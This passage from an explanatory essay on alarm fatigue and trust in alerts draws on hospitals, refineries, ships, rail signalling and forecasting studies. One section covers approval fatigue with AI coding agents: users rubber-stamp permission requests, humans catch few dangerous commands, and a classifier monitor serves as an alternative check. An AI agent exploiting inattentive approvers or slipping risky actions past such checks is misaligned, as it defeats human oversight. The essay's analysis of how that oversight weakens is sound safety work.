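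That ratio is not a PPV, because one attack can set off many alerts and an alert about a failed attack can still be correct and useful. It does show why no security team could read every alert. Real attacks also take up a lot of analysts' time. In slides on the study, Yang (2024) reports that an attack usually needed more than one analyst and that the analysis afterwards took 53 days on average.

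In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 12 people agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while those who received more than 100,000 worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. Twenty analysts splitting 100,000 alerts would each have less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift. Such teams depend on software that combines related alerts into fewer alarms, and analysts will probably never see an attack that the software misses.

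### Too much work or too much repetition?

Researchers have two main explanations for alarm fatigue. The first is that operators are overloaded, with too much to examine in the time available to sort the useful alerts from the rest. The second is that they become desensitised, responding less and less to an alert because they have seen it many times. A hospital should send fewer alerts if overload is to blame, but if the cause is desensitisation, it could keep the number the same and change how the alerts look.

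*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it recommended.

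The study tested the overload explanation by comparing clinicians. The table shows how the acceptance rate for reminders varied with each difference between clinicians, after adjusting for the other differences.

| Difference between clinicians | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient in the same year | 10% lower |
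| 100 more visits per year | No clear change |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27%. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder, close to what would happen if clinicians accepted a fixed number per visit. In that case, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, well within the study's margin of error. If so, an extra reminder would displace another without adding to the care that patients receive.

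However, clinicians may receive more reminders because they ignore them. A reminder for an overdue test may appear again at the next visit if the clinician ignored it, so clinicians who ignore reminders would receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the number had no effect on their behaviour. The result for drug alerts also fits the overload explanation poorly, since more interruptions were associated with higher acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs, may explain this result.

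That the number of visits had no effect is weak evidence that workload does not matter. The researchers counted visits per year, and a clinician with more visits may have worked more days. They did not measure time pressure within a visit, which is what the overload explanation is about.

The repeated alerts are also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treated them as a sign of overload because each one takes effort to dismiss. But clinicians could have ignored them because they had learned that repeats were rarely useful. That would be a reasonable loss of trust, and it could happen even if they had plenty of time.

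The test of desensitisation was much smaller. If people grow used to an alert, acceptance should start high and then fall. Only six new reminders had enough data to check this, with responses from 46 clinicians. Only one showed this pattern, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. However, these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year. If they had grown used to reminders in general, acceptance of a new one that looked like the rest would not have started high.

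A 2012 trial by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find that doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for desensitisation is therefore mixed. The evidence for overload is stronger, but it comes from comparing clinicians who may have differed in other ways. A hospital could test for overload more directly by sending fewer reminders to randomly chosen clinicians and measuring how often they accepted the rest.

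### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Average alarm rates can hide the moments when overload does most harm. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, often because a single fault has upset many parts of a plant at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and listed several causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, including an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective.

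The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also blames poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. The alarms were therefore not the only cause of the accident, and fewer of them might not have prevented it.

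In an alarm flood, most alarms can be true and still be of little help. A shut valve can raise the level in one vessel, lower the flow to another and change the pressure in both, and each change can set off its own alarms. The operator then has to work out the cause from these effects while more alarms arrive. At Milford Haven, the control system's indication of the valve was wrong, so the operators could not have found the cause by reading it. An overview of the process might have helped more than any single alarm, because it could have shown material flowing into part of the plant but not out.

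### Limits on alarm rates

Control rooms once had physical panels, and every alarm needed its own light, wiring and space. Adding an alarm cost money and sometimes meant removing an old one. When plants moved to computer control in the 1980s, engineers could add an alarm by typing in a value, and many added alarms for almost everything. Industry groups responded with guides to alarm management. The best known are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users; ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; and IEC 62682, an international standard based on ISA-18.2. According to a white paper published by Digital Refining, their performance measures and procedures are similar.

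Limits on alarm rates use the same arithmetic as the example of the nurse. If a ship's engineer can spend 15 minutes an hour on alarms and each takes two minutes, she can handle at most seven an hour. In an emergency, when she can give them her full attention, she can handle five in ten minutes. It therefore makes sense to set separate limits for long-run averages and short peaks, and to count alarms per operator, because halving the night watch doubles the load on those who remain even if the ship produces the same number of alarms.

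To meet a limit, engineers go through the alarms one by one, a process called rationalisation. Under IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, they document a reason for each alarm, set the value at which it sounds, give it a priority and remove it if it is unnecessary. On a hospital ward, this would mean asking what the nurse should do about each kind of alert, how soon, and what could happen if she didn't. If nobody can answer these questions about an alert, it probably shouldn't interrupt her.

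Alarms that pass this review can still sound too often. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a guide from the oil and gas producers' association, lists several remedies. A time delay keeps an alarm silent unless the problem lasts for some seconds, which helps stop a reading that hovers around its limit from setting off the alarm repeatedly. State-based suppression turns off alarms that are irrelevant in the current situation, such as a low-pressure alarm on a pump that the crew has stopped. Redundancy reduction cuts down on alarms that report the same thing.

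Delaying an alarm uses up warning time, and suppressing one can hide a real problem if the system's information about the plant is wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system falsely showed the valve as open, so a rule that suppressed alarms whenever it showed the valve as open would have relied on a false indication.

There is good evidence that fixing the most frequent alarms reduces the total number. On the ships that Lloyd's Register studied, the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of all alarms on average. On one large cruise ship, work on the top ten cut the total by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 alarms over six months. Information gathered on board then led to the removal of another 121,600, bringing the total reduction to a little under half. On a second cruise ship, the same approach cut alarms by 32% in seven days. Many of the nuisance alarms came from badly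 adjusted instruments or poor initial set-up, which crews could often fix without the manufacturer.

The first of these ships would still have had about 60 alarms an hour. Lloyd's Register counted alarms but did not measure whether crews responded faster or had fewer accidents. It also sells advice on alarm management, so independent trials would be more convincing.

Changes in response rates can mislead too. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards. Their acceptance rate doubled from 7% to 14%, but they may not have paid more attention. If they had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of 500, or 14%, without changing their behavior. To show that removing alerts helps people respond to the rest, researchers need to track the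 same useful alerts before and after the change.

### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing software and running it. Some agents ask the user for permission before each step that could do harm. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

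Approval requests add up in the same way as alerts. If an agent makes 40 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user needs 20 minutes to read them. Four agents working in parallel would need 80 minutes of the user's time every hour. A nurse who ignores an alert loses the aid's help, but when a user ignores a request, the agent stops and waits, so the quickest way to get on with the work is to approve it. Overload therefore tends to cause disuse of alarms but misuse of agents, because users approve actions without checking them.

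In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had quoted an earlier company figure of 93%. A high approval rate alone does not show inattention, and Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, almost the same rate as a user who approved everything without reading it. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise reflect less careful users, better agents or a change in which actions require permission.

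To measure attention, researchers need requests they know to be dangerous. Hyrax reports such a test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval.

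The decline within a session looks more like desensitisation than overload, since a request presumably takes no longer to read at the end than at the start. Learning could also explain it. In Guo and Yang's running-count model with equal weights, a user who starts with trust of 0.90 (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) would reach 0.98 after 50 harmless requests and have less reason to examine the next one. Selection is another possibility, because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

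Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier, a separate program that judges whether each action is safe. It became the default on several of the company's plans in August 2026. In the same test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. The comparison with human testers depends on how many safe commands each blocked, since a program that refused everything would catch all 1,053. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users therefore get fewer requests, and these come after the agent has attempted something that looked risky.

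Users may also pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they spotted a danger, but in both cases they have to read it. Individual actions still need checks after a plan is approved, because a harmless plan can lead to a harmful command.

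Some users choose what to review according to who would be harmed by a mistake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when necessary. When Claude Code reviews code on his behalf for other teams, he goes back to approving its work himself. This selective approach keeps the number of requests low enough for him to read them, which he could hardly do if he had to approve every command in all four sessions. This is one person's account on the developer's own website, so it does not show how experienced users generally supervise agents or how many errors they catch.

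## Irrelevant outputs and alerts that need no action

A nurse who has time to check every alert may still find that most give her nothing to do, even when they are correct. She may already know about the problem or have no way to fix it. The alert may also come at the wrong time or concern a colleague's task.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several hospital alerts that appear when they are irrelevant or no action is needed. One is meant to help nurses identify suicidal inpatients and request a consultation. It appears when the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient came in for something else, and it offers the nurse no action to take. Another reminds hospital doctors to verify the medicines a patient was taking at home, but it appears if a doctor opens the list before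 the pharmacists have completed their part. A similar reminder interrupts outpatient doctors who merely open the record of someone in hospital.

### A correct warning about potassium

Ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Prescribing software therefore warns a doctor who orders potassium for a patient on ramipril. Suppose the doctor ordered the supplement because a blood test had just shown that the patient's potassium was low, and has already booked another test for the morning. The warning is correct, but the doctor has already dealt with the risk.

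This warning counts as a success in accuracy statistics. If a hospital reviewed 100 such warnings and found that 95 described a real interaction, the PPV would be 95%. If the doctors had already arranged suitable blood tests in 85 of those cases, only ten of the 100 warnings would give anyone a reason to do something different. A doctor deciding whether to read the next warning cares about that 10%. The hospital could instead calculate a PPV for "prescriptions that ought to change", but someone would have to judge each patient's case, whereas software can look up an interaction in a database.

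*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* assesses whether an alert's content is correct separately from whether it is relevant to the patient. Two experienced pharmacists checked the content of 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software rated highly severe, and judged 535 (83%) correct. The other 112 included 28 potassium warnings for products that contained very little potassium, such as a laxative taken with ramipril. A doctor who sees many of these may stop reading potassium warnings and miss a dangerous one.

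### What an override rate measures

Overriding an alert means closing it and continuing with the original plan. Override rates vary enormously. Hospitals often know their own rate, even if they know little else about how staff use the alerts, because software can record overrides automatically.

| Alert | Number of alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All medication alerts in one records system, 2023 | 850,672 | 98% |
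| High blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease | 1,243 | 60% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down | 2,361 | 37% |

The figures come from *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, respectively.

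A high override rate does not show that clinicians are making mistakes. Suppose ten of every 100 alerts call for a different prescription. A doctor who changes exactly those ten prescriptions overrides 90% of the alerts. A colleague who accepts ten alerts at random also overrides 90%, but on average catches only one of the ten problems. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to decide which alerts needed a response. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade news report, describes a framework by McCoy and colleagues for doing this. The framework separates justifiable overrides from failures to follow a sound alert, and counts successes and any harm the alerts cause.

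Many overrides of the kidney disease alert may be justifiable. Clinicians who overrode it had to choose a reason from a list, and in 88% of cases they chose that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Repeating the measurement is sensible, since one high reading may not be typical of the patient. Others commented that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, or that another doctor was responsible, in which case the alert had gone to the wrong person. However, a busy clinician may pick whichever reason closes the alert fastest, and choosing "will repeat the measurement" does not prove that anyone repeated it.

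A high override rate does not prove fatigue. With the painkiller alert, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4% of the rest (37 of 949). Fatigue would presumably affect responses to both groups of alerts, so most of this difference must have another cause. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend, whereas growing fatigue should have pushed it up. Clinicians could still have been tired of alerts in general before this one was introduced. A more direct sign of fatigue would be a lasting fall, from a measured baseline, in how often clinicians respond correctly to alerts that deserve a response.

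### False alarms and unnecessary alarms in a driving simulator

Operators may forgive a useless alert if they can see why it appeared. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35. Each drove in a simulator for about 27 minutes at 35 miles per hour and met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parked car adjusting its position or a car ahead slowing gently to turn right. In the other five, the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. Half of the drivers had to search for phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

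Sixteen drivers had no warning system. Another 16 had an accurate one, which sounded only for the five dangerous events. The other two groups each heard 17 alarms, of which five were true, so both systems had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 29%. For one group, the remaining 12 were what Lees and Lee call unnecessary alarms, which accompanied the harmless events, so drivers could see the car that had caused them. For the other group, the remaining 12 were false alarms, which sounded 100 metres before or after those events and seemed random.

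| | Accurate system | Unnecessary alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Braking after an alarm that was not needed | – | 82% | 35% |

Drivers trusted the system with unnecessary alarms about as much as the accurate one, and trusted both more than the system with false alarms. The difference in braking is less informative, because drivers who heard an unnecessary alarm also saw a car they might want to brake for. It is more informative to compare them with the other three groups, who met the same cars without an alarm at that moment and braked less often at these harmless events.

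The alarms also changed how people drove in dangerous events. In the four events that developed gradually, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. In the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly. Crashes were rare in every group.

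A model of compliance based only on PPV would predict the same behaviour from both groups, since their PPV was the same. Lees and Lee explain the difference using the bases of trust that Lee and See proposed. Both systems performed badly, but drivers can learn something about how a system works from an unnecessary alarm, which they can't from a random false alarm. Lees and Lee conclude that designers should put more effort into removing false alarms than unnecessary ones.

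Another explanation is that drivers learned about the road from the unnecessary alarms. Lees and Lee designed the gradual dangers to resemble the harmless events, so drivers who heard an alarm each time a parked car moved learned to watch parked cars. Drivers in this group often reacted to a danger before the alarm sounded, so they cannot have been complying with it. A nurse may be less forgiving of a low-oxygen alert for a patient with chronic lung disease, because she learns nothing from it that she can use later.

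The drivers also had little time to become annoyed, and Lees and Lee warn that unnecessary alarms may come to irritate people over a longer period. The drivers heard 17 alarms in about 16 miles, while a road test that the paper cites recorded about one warning per 100 miles. With 16 drivers per group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

Lees and Lee classify alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the operator can understand them, and whether they are useful. This gives eight types, four of which are useless to the operator. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

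| Type of useless alarm | Did the designer intend it? | Can the operator see why it sounded? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | Low oxygen in a patient whose oxygen is always low |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | A high risk score with no reason given, for a patient who stays well |
| Nuisance | No | Yes | An alarm each time a patient brushes his teeth and shakes the sensor |
| False | No | No | An alarm from electrical noise |

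The experiment's "nuisance" alarm is narrower than a nuisance alert in the usual sense. The experiment compared only the top and bottom rows, which differ in both columns, so it doesn't show how nurses would react to an intended alert that they cannot understand. A complicated prediction model is likely to produce such alerts.

### Ships' officers who had already made up their minds

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students, graduates and other contacts of a maritime academy in Antwerp about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at charts and ship-tracking images from a simple encounter and a crowded one, and described what they would do. They then saw the images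 again with the assistant's decision and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. The assistant was simulated, and its decisions were always correct.

Most participants were comfortable with technology, and their answers did not differ significantly by age or experience. On a version of Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, they tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about positive statements about it. Their average trust was about the same in both encounters. In written comments, some welcomed help building a picture of the traffic, while others feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves or that faulty sensors would lead to wrong advice. Some also worried about information overload, distraction and more alarms on the bridge.

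Participants tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's output. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted it, because their own assessments were generally correct and a correct assistant would mostly have agreed with them. Such agreement may reassure a young officer, as one participant suggested, but it also gives officers more to read on a busy bridge.

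The comments are opinions about still pictures, so they show what experienced seafarers worry about, but not how much an assistant would distract them at sea. The 100 people who opened the survey without finishing it may also have been less interested in AI than those who completed it.

### Aircraft alerts that outlive the fault

Predictive maintenance software searches aircraft data for signs that a part will soon fail, so the airline can replace it before it delays a flight. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) reports that false alerts are testing engineers' trust in these systems, and that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

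Correct alerts can be a burden too. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025), point out that the same alert may be valuable to an engineer who plans maintenance but of little use to a controller. For a controller trying to get tonight's flights out, a part that will wear out next month is not yet a problem. An alert is also worth less to someone who already receives another about the same fault.

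One example is a valve that helps control the temperature of the air supply from a 737 MAX's engines. A seal in the valve tended to tear. The first alert for this used recordings that took one or two days to reach the ground and be processed, so Boeing built a real-time version. The supplier then modified the valve, which greatly reduced the failures and made the alerts obsolete on every aircraft with the new part. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that have reported the change, a process that has already taken years. Airlines that change their valves without reporting it will presumably keep getting the obsolete alerts.

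Sindewald and colleagues propose tracking how often airlines accept an alert and complete its task, and how often they reject the alert or let it expire. Engineers would then examine in detail the alerts that did worst. This measure can mislead, as an override rate can, and they note that a shortage of spare parts could make a good alert look bad. They also warn that never retiring alerts can lead to "operator fatigue and distrust", but they offer no measurements of either. Boeing, which sells its own alerting product, reports that it has worked with customers to reduce clutter by adjusting the logic and frequency of its alerts.

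### Reading a long answer to find out that it does not help

An accurate answer from a language model can be useless for the same reasons as an accurate alert. An analyst who asks about a suspicious login may get several paragraphs of sound but general advice about passwords. She can dismiss a familiar alert at a glance, but she has to read much of the answer to learn that it contains nothing new.

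As with checking alerts, reading the answers is worthwhile only if enough of them help. If a helpful answer saves ten minutes and each answer takes two minutes to read, more than one in five must help. If the same information took 30 seconds to read, the threshold would fall to one in 20. Counting the harm from wrong answers would raise both thresholds.

To learn what share of an aid's answers help, researchers would need to time the same kind of work with and without it, including the time analysts spend on answers they read and then discard. Testing factual accuracy or asking analysts whether they like the aid does not measure this. Researchers would also need to record who stops using the aid, because averages from the remaining users would make it look more relevant than it is.

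### Ranking alerts by severity

Many systems interrupt the operator only for the most serious alerts and show the rest less prominently. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital whose software checks prescriptions at three levels. An interception means the check stopped an inappropriate prescription.

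| Level | Alerts | Interceptions | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but produced only 1.3% of the interceptions. Doctors may have ignored them because they were easy to ignore, not because the prescriptions were fine, so the hospital can't conclude from these figures that it would lose little by switching them all off. The study attributes the many prescriptions issued for inappropriate reasons to the hospital's decision to downgrade those alerts to reminders. If half of those alerts would have led to a change had they remained warnings, the downgrade let many poor prescriptions through.

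The 97% compliance rate for mandatory alerts probably reflects how little choice doctors had, so it doesn't measure their trust in the alerts. A wrong mandatory alert also does more harm than a wrong reminder, because the doctor cannot simply carry on. The pharmacists who reviewed 647 alerts found errors in 17% of them, even though the software rated nearly all as highly severe, so a hospital should check an alert's content before making it mandatory.

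### Sending alerts to someone who can act

Severity ranking does not help if the alert goes to the wrong person. In the study of the kidney disease alert, a primary care doctor might reasonably leave a patient's blood pressure drugs to a kidney specialist. Sending the alert to the specialist would spare the primary care doctor an interruption, but the patient could be worse off if each doctor assumed the other was in charge. The software needs a record of who is responsible, and it needs to pass the alert on if that person does not respond.

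Response rates by specialty can suggest where to look for alerts that go to the wrong staff. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the painkiller alerts, while rheumatologists, who treat painful joint diseases, overrode 57%. This difference alone does not mean rheumatologists should stop receiving the alerts, because their patients may have been more likely to have taken such painkillers before. If so, the hospital should adjust the rule for patients with that history, whichever doctor they see.

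### Removing alerts without losing the ones that matter

Alerts with a known error are the safest to remove. Of the 112 alerts that the pharmacists judged incorrect, 83 came from four recurring patterns: the 28 potassium warnings, 25 about an only possible effect on heart rhythm, 22 about low-dose aspirin in patients with weak kidneys, and eight about bleeding from one pair of drugs. Correcting the four rules behind them would have raised the share of correct alerts from 83% to 95%.

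Removing correct alerts because staff override them is riskier. If a hospital stopped showing the painkiller alert for patients who have taken such drugs before, by the study's figures it would remove 60% of the alerts and 96% of the overrides, leaving an alert that clinicians almost always accept. It would also remove 567 alerts that clinicians accepted, 38% of the accepted total. The hospital's override rate would improve, but some patients could get a drug that their doctor would otherwise have changed.

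*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* applies a similar idea to allergies, using evidence in the record that a patient has tolerated a drug to identify false alerts. Such evidence is directly relevant to whether an allergy warning is true, but less relevant to the risk from painkillers, since a patient may take one safely for a week and be harmed after a year.

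Even a 98% override rate does not justify switching off a whole system. Of 850,672 alerts in a year, there were still about 17,000 that clinicians did not override. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a review in which 17 of 23 studies found a statistically significant benefit from alerts that interrupt prescribing. The review could not establish which categories of alert work best, so a hospital has to test this itself. Before removing a rule, it could hide that rule's alerts from staff on a few wards, keep recording them, and have a pharmacist check each day whether any patient needed one.

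## Weak adaptivity to context, correction and change

Many irrelevant alerts come from software that does not adapt to context, correction or change. For example, a ward's low-oxygen alarm might use one limit for every patient, including a man whose chronic lung disease keeps his oxygen below that limit. The nurse dismisses the alarm and records that the reading is normal for him, but her correction has no effect and the alarm sounds again the next night. If the hospital later buys sensors that read two points lower and nobody adjusts the limit, the alarm will start to sound for healthy patients too.

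These failures affect trust differently. The nurse can learn that the alarm is unreliable for patients with lung disease and still trust it for others. When the alarm repeats an error she has corrected, she has less reason to correct it again. The new sensors may damage trust the most, because they make what she has learned about the alarm out of date without her knowing.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

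Parts of the British railway use Automated Route Setting (ARS), software that sets train routes. It follows the timetable and has rules for deciding which train goes first when some are late. A signaller monitors it and can set a route before ARS does, or switch ARS off for a section of track. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers must predict it from experience.

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 signallers at four control centres, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. During 24 sessions of 90 minutes, an observer recorded every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS". On average, they spent 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening. Time spent intervening ranged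 from 1% to 19%, and it differed a lot between signallers at the same workstation, even though they handled nearly the same traffic.

All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. For example, if a signaller hears by telephone that a train has broken down at a platform, software that works from the timetable might still send the next train in behind it. Most signallers thought ARS less competent than themselves, and their overall trust was neutral, yet only one chose to work without it. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn when to trust ARS and take over in other situations. This would be well-calibrated trust, but ARS still helps least with workload when signallers are busiest.

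To find out which beliefs went with heavier use of ARS, Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least at similar work. After they excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, 19 people remained. Signallers who intervened less trusted ARS more and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated its feedback, predictability and reliability higher, but not its competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical work, whereas Muir and Moray's laboratory study found that competence mattered most.

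The evidence that understanding matters is stronger than the evidence that competence doesn't. All the signallers agreed that ARS does well in normal running, so their answers to that statement could not differ between those who intervened often and those who did not, however much competence mattered to them. The study also made 57 comparisons with few people, testing 19 statements for differences in monitoring, intervention and unrelated activity. About three comparisons would be significant by chance. Nine were, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some individual results.

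Understanding ARS could plausibly reduce unnecessary interventions. A signaller who doesn't know why ARS is holding a train may set the route herself to be safe, even if the reason is sound, which uses up time that ARS is meant to save. However, the study cannot show that understanding came first. Signallers who already trusted ARS may have intervened less and felt that they understood it because it rarely surprised them.

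### Errors that return after a correction

A recurring error can damage trust far more than a single failure. In the earlier running-count example, one false alarm lowered a nurse's trust from 0.90 to 0.82. Ten false alarms from the same faulty limit would lower it to 0.45 if she counted each as a separate failure. She could instead treat them as one fault and ignore only that kind of alarm, if she recognised that they shared a cause.

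People may expect software to repeat its errors even if they have never seen it do so. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people less likely to avoid its advice.

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether watching software improve has a similar effect. Their 452 online participants imagined running a call centre and forecast daily call numbers from details such as recent sales and the day of the week. They made eight practice forecasts, then a ninth that determined their bonus. Some saw an adviser's forecasts during practice, while others saw its advice only in the last round. The adviser was either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert", and both gave the same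 forecasts.

In the last round, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's forecast and could then change their own. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice. If someone first forecast 5,000 calls, saw advice of 6,000 and changed her forecast to 5,600, she gave the advice a weight of 60%. The table shows the average weights.

| What participants had seen in practice | Software | Human expert |
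|---|---|---|
| No advice | 75% | 58% |
| An adviser whose errors stayed about the same | 40% | 64% |
| An adviser whose errors shrank | 64% | 55% |

People relied much less on the software after seeing it make errors, unless it improved. The improving software had a higher average error during practice, 6.3% compared with 5.5% for the software that did not improve, so a better record does not explain the difference. Its error started at 12%, and both had an error of 4.5% in the eighth round.

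Some of the drop in reliance may have been justified. In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the software that did not improve. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination gives each a weight of 50%. If the software's error is 4.5% and the person's is 5.5%, the software's weight should be about 60%. By this rough standard, people gave the improving software about the right weight and the other software slightly too little. The 75% they gave to software they had never seen was probably too much, so part of the fall to 40% moved them closer to the right weight.

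Later studies also suggest that people respond well to signs of learning. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, by Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), reports experiments with 905 participants in which the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people made more use of algorithms labelled "learning". Such a label is easy to add, but it would encourage misuse of software that does not learn.

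Letting people change a model's output is another way to increase its use. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast school pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% of those who could not alter the model's forecasts chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

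The second study, with 816 online workers, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Of those who could not adjust the model, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles does little to fix errors that average 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control over the result, however slight. The effect also appeared with a different forecasting task and with human forecasts. In a further study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

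Being able to adjust the model also mattered after people had seen its errors. In the third study, 818 participants completed ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without adjustment in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts. Those who could adjust the forecasts also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. However, those who had to accept them made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how inaccurate they would have been.

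Adjustments did not make the forecasts much better. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. The average error was 20.3 for people who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. A tight limit on changes therefore worked well in this task, where people had no information that the model lacked. The same limit could be dangerous on a hospital ward, where a nurse may know that a sensor has come loose. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when people have important extra information.

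Participants in Berger's and Dietvorst's experiments could not correct an aid and then see whether it repeated the error. The experiments suggest that visible improvement and a little control make people more willing to use an aid. They do not show how much trust a nurse would regain if the hospital changed the oxygen limit after she reported it, or how much she would lose if the hospital asked for her corrections and did nothing with them.

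### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the cases it is used on have changed. Researchers call this dataset shift, or drift when it happens gradually. For example, a sepsis model trained on patients from 2018 had no COVID-19 cases in its training data.

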